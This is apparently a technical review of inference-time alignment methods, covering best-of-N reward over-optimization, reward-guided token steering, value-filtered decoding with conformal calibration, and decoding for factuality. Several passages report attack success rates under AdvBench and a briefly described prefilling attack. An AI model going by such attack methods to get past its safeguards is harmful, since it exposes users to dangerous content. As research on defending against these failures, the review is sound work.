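This reward model ranks 99% of replies correctly, which would be an excellent score on an ordinary accuracy test. But when it chooses from N = 256 replies, it picks a flawed one 92% of the time.

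Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their bound on the shortfall has one term that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as good replies become more likely to turn up, and another that grows with √N, as errors in the reward model do. They also construct cases where the shortfall grows with √N. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under fairly broad conditions, the average true reward has at most one turning point as N increases, so once it has risen and started to fall, it will not recover at a larger N.

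Experiments show the same pattern. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, drew up to 512 replies per question from Llama 3.2 3B and used a reward model called OASST to choose one. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 replies. On the harder and more varied BigBench-Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The top-ranked reply out of 1,000 to a laundry problem worked through four tidy steps and got the answer wrong, while a short, correct reply to another problem ranked 976th.

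The size of the drop depends heavily on the reward model. Huang and colleagues tested Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K with N = 8,192 and four reward models. OASST, the smallest, left accuracy 5.6% below that of a single draw. The other three raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%, with the largest model giving the largest gain. So a very large N can still improve accuracy on problems like these if the reward model is good. Mathematics has definite answers, though, so it is harder to know whether a reward model for harmlessness is equally reliable.

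### Is best-of-N the right rule?

Even with the ideal N, best-of-N may not make the best use of an imperfect reward model. Huang and colleagues prove that its shortfall can shrink only in proportion to the two-thirds power of the reward model's error, while the best possible method's shortfall shrinks in direct proportion to the error. In such cases, cutting the reward model's error a thousandfold would reduce best-of-N's shortfall only a hundredfold.

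Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N using different measures. Block also co-wrote the earlier paper. They judge a method by its true win rate, and a reward model by how often it ranks two typical replies in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal, and the more complicated method that Huang and colleagues propose can be much worse. Sriraman and Block argue that win rates are closer to practice, since people usually train reward models on comparisons and no one observes a "true" numerical reward. They agree that too large an N does damage.

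For safety, the older measure, average reward, has some advantage over win rate, which counts a slightly clumsy reply and a lethal one as one loss each. Sriraman and Block show that a reward model can order pairs of replies well without guaranteeing a good average reward. The optimality result therefore offers little reassurance to an operator mainly worried about rare, severe harm.

### Softer and more cautious selection

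The simplest remedy for over-optimization is to choose the right N. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds this N from a set of replies that have both a reward-model score and a trusted score. The trusted scores may come from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every request. The calibration happens only once, but its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the trusted scores.

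*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a less aggressive selection method, which draws N replies and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). As N grows, the distribution of chosen replies approaches the KL-regularized target instead of concentrating on the highest score, and its divergence from that target shrinks in proportion to 1/N. For rewards between 0 and 1, β = 0.5 and N = 16, the divergence is at most 0.09 nats. With β = 0.1, guaranteeing the same bound would take roughly 60,000 draws.

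In the example with flawed replies, soft selection with a β of 0.2 returns a good reply about 78% of the time once N is large, and drawing more replies does not lower that rate further. Best-of-N does slightly better at its peak, at 83%, but falls to 8% at N = 256. The protection from soft selection depends on the flawed replies being only slightly overrated. If they scored 2.0 instead of 1.0, soft selection would return them about 91% of the time.

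Huang and colleagues' method, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each reply a weight that grows linearly, not exponentially, with how far its score exceeds a cut-off. Its performance guarantee holds however large N becomes. With the weak OASST reward model, it turned the 5.6% loss on GSM8K into a 0.9% gain. With the strongest reward model, it did slightly worse than plain best-of-N (12.4% against 13.1%). Many of the differences in their tests were not statistically significant.

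Yu and colleagues consider that method too conservative because it treats all unusual replies alike. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies. When the prediction is poor, the reply is probably unlike anything the reward model can judge reliably, so they subtract a penalty from the reply's score. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, where the reward model was much less reliable, choosing replies by the penalty alone gave 22.1% at N = 512, compared with 11.0% when the penalty was combined with the reward score.

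The penalty favours replies that are typical of the base policy, which suits mathematics problems that the model usually solves. But if a model usually complies with some harmful request, a refusal would be unusual, and the penalty might count against it. Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to safety tasks but tested only reasoning.

### Checking a reply in segments

Best-of-N and ordinary rejection sampling waste most of what they generate. A reply that goes wrong in its first sentence still runs to the end before the reward model sees it. Li and colleagues' method, Cascade Reward Sampling (CARDS), applies rejection sampling to short segments instead:

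1. Generate tokens until the model becomes uncertain about the next one, or until the segment reaches a limit such as 32 tokens.
2. Score the whole text so far with the reward model.
3. Keep the segment if the score reaches a threshold. If it falls short, keep it with a probability that shrinks as the gap grows, and otherwise discard it and draw a new one.
4. Raise the threshold as the reply gets longer, and repeat until the reply is complete.

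The uncertainty test is used to find natural breaks, since a model's uncertainty tends to be lower in the middle of a phrase than at the start of a new one. These breaks matter because CARDS uses a reward model trained on complete replies in place of a value function. Li and colleagues found that the reward model's scores were more accurate on segments cut at these points than on segments of fixed length.

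Generating 100 replies of up to 128 tokens with Llama 7B took 234.7 minutes using best-of-20 and 75.8 minutes using CARDS, 68% less. With Mistral 7B, CARDS cut the time by 80%, from 236.7 minutes to 48.4. It also needed far fewer model calls than methods that score every candidate token. CARDS did little for safety in absolute terms, as AdvBench attacks still succeeded 93% of the time on Llama 7B and 63% on Mistral 7B.

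CARDS might save less time over best-of-N on a production server. Both methods took about 0.05 seconds per model call, which suggests that the calls ran one after another. A server can generate the best-of-N candidates in parallel, but this is harder with CARDS because it rejects segments at different moments in different replies. When Li and colleagues processed four requests together with Mistral 7B, model calls per reply rose from 568 to 927 and the average reward fell from 12.2 to 9.7.

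### Choosing N

Each extra reply takes as much compute to generate as the first. With N = 16 and replies of 400 tokens, the system generates 6,400 tokens, discards 6,000 of them, and runs the reward model 16 times. The benefit of extra replies also shrinks quickly. If each reply has a 20% chance of success, going from 4 replies to 16 raises the chance of at least one success by 38 percentage points, while going from 16 to 64 raises it by fewer than 3 and takes four times the compute.

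Generating the replies in parallel limits the delay, but the system still has to wait for the slowest one and then for the scores. It also can't stream the reply, because it can't choose one until all of them are complete. A user who would normally see the first words within a second may have to wait many seconds. That may be acceptable for a report generated in the background but not for a voice assistant. CARDS could in principle stream each segment after accepting it, since it never goes back to an accepted segment.

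Developers can choose N by experiment:

- Draw a large number of replies, say 256, to each of several hundred realistic requests, at the sampling settings that the application will use.
- Score them all with the reward model, and have people or a stronger model judge their true quality.
- For each smaller N, repeatedly pick N replies at random from the 256 and record the true quality of the one with the highest reward score.
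- Choose the smallest N that comes close to the best result, within the limits on cost and delay.

The reward model's own score can't replace the independent judgement, because it keeps rising with N even when quality is falling. Reading the highest-scoring replies also helps, since any flaw the reward model scores highly will be most common there. For safety, the developer should track the rate of severe failures separately, because average quality can improve while that rate gets worse.

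If quality hardly improves with N, the independent judgements can show why. If some of the 256 replies are good but the system rarely picks them, the reward model needs improvement. If almost none are good, the model generating the replies needs better training or a better prompt. The best N found in testing applies only to that combination of model, sampling settings and reward model, so changing any of them requires a new test.

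## Steering the choice of each token

Token-level steering intervenes while the model is writing a reply, rather than choosing among finished ones. At each step, it changes the token distribution according to a safety or quality score, so that the reply can turn away from harm before it is complete. This is difficult because a single token is rarely harmful in itself, so the score must reflect how the reply is likely to end if it continues from that token.

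### Why banning unsafe tokens is not enough

The simplest kind of steering is a mask, which removes every token that can no longer lead to an acceptable reply and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Developers often use masks to keep output within a formal grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language.

Suppose a reply can begin with token A, with probability 0.9, or token B, with probability 0.1. The model reaches a safe ending only 10% of the time after A, but always after B. Because a safe ending is possible after either token, the mask allows both and blocks only the unsafe endings later on. As a result, 90% of replies begin with A.

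Now suppose the system instead generated 1,000 ordinary replies and threw away the unsafe ones. Of the 900 that begin with A, 90 would survive, along with all 100 that begin with B, so only 47% of the safe replies (90 of 190) would begin with A. Masking makes the model choose A, the more dangerous opening, almost twice as often, and then forces it to finish with text it would rarely have written. Checks for harm are also imperfect, so some unsafe endings will get through.

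Grammar masks cause the same distortion. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a model that gives equal probability to all 32 strings of five zeros and ones, and a grammar that allows 17 of them: 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1. Each valid string should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all strings start with 0 and the mask then permits only more zeros. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) points out that the remedy is to weight each token by the probability that the model will then complete a valid text. Calculating this exactly is generally impractical, *GrammarRL* (2026) notes, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations.

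A value function supplies the missing weight. If r is the score of a complete reply, then

V(text so far) = average of r(complete reply) when the base policy writes the rest

When r is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, the value is the probability of a safe ending: 0.1 after A and 1 after B. Multiplying each token's probability by its value gives 0.09 for A and 0.1 for B, which rescale to 47% and 53%. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that doing this at every step with exact values reproduces the correct distribution over whole replies.

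Practical methods train a model to estimate the value of each candidate token. Measuring the values directly, for example by generating 100 continuations of each candidate and counting the safe ones, would be far too slow to repeat at every step.

### Early methods

The first methods aimed at topic, tone and style more than at safety. *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) paired a language model with a small classifier for an attribute such as positive sentiment. At each step, the method shifted the model's internal activations in the direction that would raise the classifier's score. *GeDi* (2020) guided generation with a second language model, trained both to write text of a given class and to tell the classes apart.

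Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, needed only the main model's output scores. They trained a predictor to judge from a partial text whether the finished text would have some attribute, and combined the two models with Bayes' rule:

p(token | text, attribute) ∝ p(token | text) × p(attribute | text + token)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. The second factor is effectively a value function, and the multiplication is the same one that gave 47% for token A. Yang and Klein tested the method on poetry, topic control and formality in translation.

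DExperts, also from 2021, took its guidance from a pair of smaller language models. As Einbinder and colleagues describe it, an "expert" raises the probability of desirable tokens and an "anti-expert" lowers that of undesirable ones. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, use a similar pair, a small model before and after preference training, and multiply the main model's probabilities by

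( p_after(token) / p_before(token) )^β

They call the logarithm of this ratio an implicit value function, whereas an explicit one is a model that a developer trains directly to score partial texts. In their tests, the implicit kind worked better for adjusting single tokens and the explicit kind for ranking longer chunks. Rohatgi and colleagues offer the explanation that both models assign proper probabilities to whole texts, which keeps the implicit function's errors consistent from one step to the next. Those errors therefore do not build up over a long reply the way an explicit estimator's can.

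### Controlled decoding and ARGS

Controlled decoding, which Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, reweights each token exponentially:

q(token) ∝ p(token) × exp( λ V(text + token) )

At λ = 0 the distribution does not change, and a larger λ favours high-value tokens more strongly. At each token, the rule maximizes λ times the expected value minus the KL divergence from the base policy. This is close to, but not the same as, the KL-regularized target for whole replies. Matching that target exactly would mean weighting each token by the average of exp(λr) over its continuations, whereas controlled decoding averages r first and then takes the exponential.

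Mudgal and colleagues trained their value function in two ways. In the first, they generated replies with the base policy, scored each finished reply, and trained the function to predict that score from every partial version of the reply. The second method uses the fact that the value of a partial text equals the average value one token later, weighted by the token probabilities. Training pushes each estimate towards that average, and towards the true score at the end of the reply. The second method can use existing replies, including ones that the base policy did not write.

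For helpfulness and harmlessness, Mudgal and colleagues found that steering PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, one token at a time improved little on the alternatives. A blockwise version, which draws several continuations of up to 32 tokens and keeps the one with the highest estimated value, did much better but still fell short of best-of-N. The value estimates were probably part of the problem. They identified the preferred reply of a pair about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training signal.

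ARGS, from Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, adds the score instead of multiplying by it. It takes the k most likely tokens and gives each one

score(token) = p(token) + w × r(text + token)

where w sets the weight of the reward. The greedy version picks the highest score, and a stochastic version samples in proportion to the exponential of the scores. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, greedy ARGS raised the average reward of a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B by 19.56% over plain greedy decoding. The reward model that steered the replies also graded them, which makes this weak evidence of better quality, although GPT-4 preferred the ARGS reply or called a tie in 64.33% of comparisons. The average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, and a large w also made the replies less relevant to the prompt.

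The formula above follows Einbinder and colleagues. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the logarithm of the probability instead, which turns the stochastic version into exponential reweighting over the top k tokens. A published value of w therefore means little unless the developer knows which of the two formulas it belongs to.

Rashid and colleagues also found a more basic flaw in ARGS, which scores unfinished text with a reward model trained only on finished replies. They prove that this training leaves the scores of partial texts undetermined. In the extreme case, a reward model could give zero to every partial text and the right score to every complete one. It would fit its training data perfectly but offer no guidance until the last token. They propose training on partial texts too, treating the opening of a preferred reply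 as preferable to the opening of a rejected one.

A newer comparison suggests that ARGS helps somewhat against attacks, but less than choosing among 64 complete replies (best-of-64). Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, tested Llama 3.1 8B under a prefilling attack, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of a harmful reply. The attack succeeded 54.0% of the time with ordinary decoding, 43.1% with greedy ARGS and 34.3% with best-of-64. The refusal rate for harmless requests also fell, from 6.0% with ordinary decoding to 4.0% with ARGS and 0.4% with best-of-64.

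### Three rules applied to the same tokens

In value-filtered decoding, the method that Einbinder and colleagues proposed in May 2026, a token's value only decides whether the token is allowed:

q(token) = p(token) / Z if V(text + token) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Here c is a threshold, and Z is the total probability of the tokens that reach it. Among all distributions that exclude the tokens below the threshold, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy.

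Suppose a user asks how to open all the fire hydrants in town, and the model's reply can start in three ways. The numbers are made up.

| Opening | Base probability | Value | Exponential, λ = 2 | Exponential, λ = 10 | Greedy ARGS, w = 1 | Filter, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.6 | 0.2 | 28% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Sorry | 0.3 | 0.9 | 57% | 89% | 100% | 75% |
| Tampering | 0.1 | 0.8 | 15% | 11% | 0% | 25% |

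Without steering, 47% of replies would be safe. If each rule chose only the first token and the base policy wrote the rest, 69% or 89% would be safe with exponential reweighting, 90% with ARGS and 87.5% with the filter.

The rules differ more in their other effects. With λ = 2, exponential reweighting still starts 28% of replies with "Sure". A λ of 10 almost eliminates that opening, but it also makes "Sorry" about eight times as likely as "Tampering", up from three times, although both usually lead to safe replies. The filter keeps the original three-to-one ratio. Greedy ARGS always picks "Sorry", which scores 1.2, compared with 0.8 for "Sure" and 0.9 for "Tampering". If w were below about 0.43, it would always pick "Sure".

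The two methods differ most when nothing is wrong. If the three values were 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, the filter would leave the distribution alone, while exponential reweighting with λ = 10 would raise the first token from 60% to 66%. That shift is small at one step, but over hundreds of tokens such shifts will almost certainly change the text. The main argument for a threshold is that most requests to most services are harmless, and a steering method that changes every reply risks making the style, accuracy and helpfulness of those replies worse without making them safer.

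### How value-filtered decoding works

The filter doesn't need a value for every token in the vocabulary. Einbinder and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Draw one token from the base policy's distribution.
2. Estimate the value of the text with that token added, and accept the token if the estimate is at least c.
3. If it is lower, draw K − 1 more candidates and accept the first one that passes.
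4. If all K candidates fail, use the one with the highest estimated value.
5. Add the chosen token to the text and repeat until the model emits its end marker.

An accepted token is an exact random draw from the filtered distribution. Einbinder and colleagues call step 4 the fallback, though it only chooses a last-resort token and does not pass the request to another model. If the tokens that pass have total probability Z, all K candidates fail with probability (1 − Z)ᴷ. With K = 40, this is negligible when Z is 40%, but it is 45% when Z is 2%. A token chosen by the fallback can have an arbitrarily low value, so an operator should count how often the fallback is used.

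With exact values, the filter never lowers the chance that a reply ends safely. The proof works backwards from the end of the reply. The value of a partial text is the average of the values one token later. Once the text has reached the threshold, that average is at least c, and every token the filter removes has a value below c. Removing values below an average can only raise it. The same argument applies at the last token, then the one before, and so on back to the start.

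Einbinder and colleagues also show that, from any text the filter has accepted, the chance of a safe ending is at least c. With exact values, the guarantee is stronger. Any threshold above zero would block an unsafe reply at its final token, because a complete reply has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. The threshold then determines how early the filter intervenes. In the example with tokens A and B, a threshold of 0.05 accepts A, so 90% of replies still begin with it, as they do under masking. A threshold of 0.2 rejects A. Neither threshold gives A the 47% share it has among the model's own safe replies, so the filter is a compromise that does not recover that distribution.

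### Limiting unnecessary interventions

An intervention is unnecessary if the base policy's reply would have been safe without it. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens when the values are exact. Let p be the probability that the base policy's reply to a given prompt is safe. Among replies that would have been safe, the share in which the value ever drops below c is at most

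c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p) / p

where the average runs over the prompts behind those safe replies. If p is 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.2 disturbs at most 2.8% of safe replies and a threshold of 0.5 at most 11%.

The proof follows the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, as the reply grows. When p is 0.9, the odds start at 1 to 9. If V falls below 0.2, they have risen above 4 to 1, which is 36 times the starting level. Among replies that turn out to be safe, the expected odds at the next step always equal the current odds. Since the odds also cannot be negative, by Ville's inequality the chance that they ever grow 36-fold is at most 1 in 36, or 2.8%.

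This argument fails for an estimated value because its movements need not form a fair game. The estimate might drop sharply whenever the word "poisonous" appears, even in a reply that warns about chlorine gas, and recover a few words later. Safe replies would then cross the threshold far more often than the formula allows. The estimators in the experiments ranked replies well, scoring a random safe reply above a random unsafe one about 94% to 96% of the time. But their probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so nobody could rely on the formula.

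The repair is conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from observed replies and doesn't assume that the estimates are accurate. The developer first chooses α, the largest acceptable share of safe replies to disturb, and then:

1. collects n replies from the base policy that a judge has labelled safe
2. records the lowest estimated value that each reply reaches at any token
3. sets c as high as possible while no more than ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 of these lowest values fall below it, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

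With 999 safe replies and an α of 5%, at most 49 may fall below the threshold, so c equals the 50th-lowest value. The filter will then disturb a new safe reply with probability at most 5%, as long as the new prompts and replies come from the same distribution as the calibration set. A sudden change in what users ask would break that condition. The 5% limit also applies only to the average across all safe replies, so the filter could disturb 2% of safe replies about cooking and 30% of those about medicine.

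The guarantee also does not cover how many unsafe replies the filter catches. Even an estimator that produced random numbers would satisfy it, because calibration would choose a very low threshold. Any gain in safety has to come from a better estimator, which allows a higher threshold for the same α.

### What the experiments found

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on three base models, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B, with prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared it with ordinary decoding, ARGS, controlled decoding and a token-by-token version of CARDS, and gave all the steering methods the same value estimator. The filter's replies were much closer to the base model's than those of the other steering methods. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was comparable to theirs and sometimes better, though not on PKU-SafeRLHF,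 where it had no advantage.

The results for HH-RLHF with K = 40 show what each setting costs. Without steering, 84% of replies were harmless.

| α | Harmless | Helpful | Replies left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

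The filter did not measurably improve safety at an α of 0.05, which a cautious operator might choose. Cutting harmful replies from 16% to 6.5% meant allowing the filter to disturb up to 45% of safe ones. Disturbing a reply does not necessarily make it worse, and the drop in helpfulness from 50% to 45% is within the margin of error. A working filter should also cause some drop, because the helpfulness judge counted compliance with harmful requests as helpful.

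The first row also suggests why a low α achieves so little. The filter changed about 17% of replies. If it changed no more than 5% of the safe replies, they account for only about 4 of those 17 percentage points, so it must have changed most of the harmful ones. Yet the share of harmful replies barely fell. The estimator apparently detected the risk, but the replacement tokens rarely made the replies safe. With a low threshold, the filter acts only when a reply is already likely to end up harmful, and it accepts any token that just meets the threshold.

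Filtering can also make individual replies worse. Without the filter, Mistral 7B declined to explain how to make Molotov cocktails and suggested safe alternatives, but with the filter on at an α of 0.25, it began to describe one. The proof that filtering never reduces safety applies only to average safety and assumes exact values, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular reply will be at least as safe as it would have been without the filter.

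With K = 40, the fallback rate was below 10% in every case except HH-RLHF with an α of 0.85, where it reached 68%. Einbinder and colleagues advise against an α that high because it does little to preserve the base model's behaviour.

### How well the filter tolerates errors

Errors affect a threshold filter only if they move a token across the threshold. In the fire-hydrant example, errors of up to 0.2 in any of the values would not change the filter's choice at c = 0.5. Exponential reweighting responds to every error, and more strongly when λ is large. Einbinder and colleagues prove that errors of up to η can move its distribution by at most tanh(λη/2) in total variation, the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. For η = 0.1, this is 0.46 when λ is 10 but only 0.01 when λ is 0.2. However, if many tokens lie close to the filter's threshold, a small error can admit or exclude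 all of them.

To test this, the researchers added random noise to the value estimates. They measured the noise as a multiple of the estimates' standard deviation. The table gives the share of harmless replies, first for the filter and then for controlled decoding.

| Noise | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no steering | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.935 / 0.905 | 0.935 / 0.795 | 0.925 / 0.885 |
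| 0.25 | 0.935 / 0.915 | 0.920 / 0.830 | 0.905 / 0.885 |
| 0.5 | 0.930 / 0.880 | 0.910 / 0.825 | 0.915 / 0.905 |
| 1 | 0.925 / 0.890 | 0.850 / 0.825 | 0.890 / 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.945 / 0.890 | 0.875 / 0.795 | 0.895 / 0.870 |

The filter did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but many of the gaps are small. On HH-RLHF without noise, the gap is 0.03 (0.935 against 0.905), and each figure has a standard error of about 0.02. The gap of 0.14 on PKU-SafeRLHF is much more convincing.

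The comparison also used controlled decoding at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting the researchers tried. They chose it to match the filter's estimated safety constraint, but at that strength the method can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 1.22. It therefore barely uses the value estimates, and noise in them can't do much harm. On PKU-SafeRLHF, noise lowered the filter's performance more than controlled decoding's, but the filter stayed ahead because it had started so much higher. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the filter still works with poor estimates than that exponential reweighting breaks down.

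A more basic concern is that the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, labelled the replies used to train the value estimator and judged the final results. It was also one of the three base models. If it consistently misses some kind of harm, the estimator will learn to allow that harm and the evaluation will count the result as a success. Einbinder and colleagues repeatedly revised the judge's instructions to improve its agreement with their own labels, after which it matched them on 256 of 280 examples (91.4%). The 8.6% disagreement rate is larger than many of the differences in the table. A developer who repeats the experiment should use a different judge for the final test and have people check a sample.

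### Errors in long replies

Token-level steering uses the estimator at every step, so even small errors can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the estimator overrates one harmless token by a small proportion ε and is otherwise exact. When the system multiplies probabilities by these estimates, the distribution over complete replies drifts from the correct one by an amount that grows with ε√H, where H is the number of tokens. An error that hardly matters over 25 tokens has 20 times the effect over 10,000. Scoring complete replies exactly doesn't fix this by itself, because the system has already chosen the earlier tokens by then.

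The VGB algorithm lets a system backtrack by treating generation as a random walk that can add a token or delete the last one. Deletion becomes more likely when the continuations look poor compared with the current text. If the system can score complete replies exactly, the walk converges on the correct distribution even when its estimates for partial texts are imperfect. The number of steps needed for this guarantee grows at least with the square of the reply's length, and a service cannot stream text that it may later delete. The experiments covered brackets, short Python tests and similar constrained tasks, so they do not show how well backtracking would work for safety.

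### What an implementer needs

Token-level steering requires much deeper access to the model than best-of-N does. Controlled decoding and ARGS need the probabilities of the candidate tokens at every step and a way to change which token is chosen. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) ruled out hosted services such as OpenAI's because they did not then expose the full token distribution. Einbinder and colleagues' filter draws its candidates by ordinary sampling, but its estimator is an activation probe, a small network that reads the deployed model's internal states. In practice, this requires running an open-weight model or being the provider.

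The value estimator must judge unfinished text, so a reward model trained only on complete replies is a poor substitute. For each collection of prompts, Einbinder and colleagues trained theirs on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 labelled replies each, for a total of 80,000 or 120,000 replies. They used each reply's final label as the target at every token in that reply. Liu and colleagues use a pair of models to guide the main model, which avoids this training if a suitable pair already exists, but the pair must share the main model's vocabulary.

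A value also depends on the model that will write the rest of the reply. An opening that is safe with one model may be dangerous with another, and a new system prompt or temperature can also change the risk. Mudgal and colleagues found, however, that the blockwise form of their value function still worked on a larger PaLM 2 model without retraining. A probe is harder to transfer because it reads the internal states of one particular model.

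Einbinder and colleagues set aside 1,000 examples per collection for calibration and used only the safe ones, which made up 79% to 86% of them. As when choosing N, a developer should use realistic requests and the application's own sampling settings, and recalibrate after any change. The harmful examples are worth keeping for a separate test, because calibrating on safe replies doesn't measure how much harm gets through.

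These methods vary widely in how much compute they need. ARGS with k = 10 runs its reward model 1,280 times for a reply of 128 tokens. The method of Liu and colleagues runs two extra models for every token, though these can be much smaller than the main one. Value-filtered decoding needs less compute when it rarely intervenes, because it draws extra candidates only after rejecting the first. On HH-RLHF, raising α from 0.05 to 0.85 reduced its speed by about a third. It never revises an accepted token, so a service can still stream the reply as the model writes it.

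## Tuning decoding for honesty

A safety score will not catch a reply that is harmless and well worded but false. Several methods target false statements directly. They can recover a correct answer if the model already assigns it some probability, and they can help determine when a system should not answer, but they cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

### Accuracy, calibration and honesty

Askell and colleagues' definition of honesty covers both true information and suitable confidence. The methods below affect these differently, so it helps to separate three properties:

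- A statement is accurate if it is true.
- A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy.
- A model is honest if it states what it takes to be true.

A model whose training data ends before an election may name the previous president, which is honest but inaccurate. A model that invents a birthday and happens to be right is accurate, but it is badly calibrated if it presents the date as certain. Honesty is harder to test than accuracy or calibration, because a researcher needs evidence beyond the model's answer of what the model takes to be true.

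Decoding can improve accuracy only up to a limit. Suppose that, on many questions, a well-calibrated model gives one name a probability of 60% and another 40%. Sampling from those probabilities produces the correct name 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Greedy decoding always picks the more probable name and is right 60% of the time. No sampling rule can do better, because the probabilities hold no further information about which name is correct.

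*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that, across nine Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, the correct concept had a probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of the wrong answers. The share rose with model size, so larger models may have more to gain from better decoding. When the model lacks the fact altogether, giving it new evidence is a better remedy. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, cites a test in which adding search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's strict accuracy on time-sensitive questions by 47 percentage points.

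Sharper sampling can make calibration worse. In the example with two names, a temperature of 0.5 makes the first name appear in 69% of draws, although it is still right only 60% of the time. Training can have a similar effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it. Developers should therefore test any measure of confidence on questions with known answers before relying on it.

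### Less randomness later in the sentence

Ordinary top-p sampling uses the same limit for every token. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, argue that randomness does more damage late in a sentence, when the earlier words leave fewer true ways to finish it. "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot yet be false, but the model's continuation, "a Lutheran minister", was. Their factual-nucleus sampling lowers top-p as the sentence goes on:

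pₜ = max( ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹ )

t counts the tokens in the current sentence, λ sets how fast top-p falls, and ω is the lowest value it can reach. Top-p resets to p at the start of each sentence. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, top-p is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth, 0.35 for the tenth, and 0.3 from the twelfth onwards.

Lee and colleagues tested these settings on a model with 1.3 billion parameters. An entity error is a name, date or similar item that doesn't appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. Diversity measures how many different four-word sequences appear across ten continuations of the same prompt.

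| Method | Entity errors | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p of 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

Factual-nucleus sampling gets most of the accuracy of greedy decoding with much less repetition. But most errors remain even without randomness. The largest model, with 530 billion parameters, still had an entity error rate of 20.9% under greedy decoding. It credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, instead of Nicholas Sparks. Extra training on Wikipedia helped more. Combined with factual-nucleus sampling, it cut this model's error rate from 33.3% under ordinary top-p to 14.5%.

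These models only continued text and were far less capable than current assistants. Position in the sentence is also a crude guide to where the facts are, since a sentence can open with a date. *REAL Sampling* (2024) instead estimates the risk of a false statement at each token and sets top-p accordingly. Both methods need control over top-p at every step, which rules out hosted models that no longer accept a custom top-p.

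### Contrasting layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which refines the output of the one before. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, start from the idea that factual knowledge tends to show up in the later layers, while earlier ones favour whatever sounds plausible. At each token, their method (short for Decoding by Contrasting Layers) works as follows:

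1. Compute the token distribution from the final layer and also from several earlier layers, as if the model ended there.
2. Choose the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the final one.
3. Discard every token that has less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the final layer.
4. Score each remaining token by log(final probability / earlier probability), and apply softmax to the scores.

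The softmax cancels the logarithm, so each token's new probability is proportional to the ratio. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a probability of 0.5 in both layers, while "Olympia" rises from 0.05 to 0.4. The ratios are 1 and 8, so the new probability of "Olympia" is 89%, although greedy decoding would have chosen "Seattle". Step 3 is necessary because an absurd token that rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 has a ratio of 100 and would otherwise become the most likely choice.

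Chuang and colleagues tested four LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. DoLa raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers by 12 to 17 percentage points and slowed generation by only 1% to 8%.

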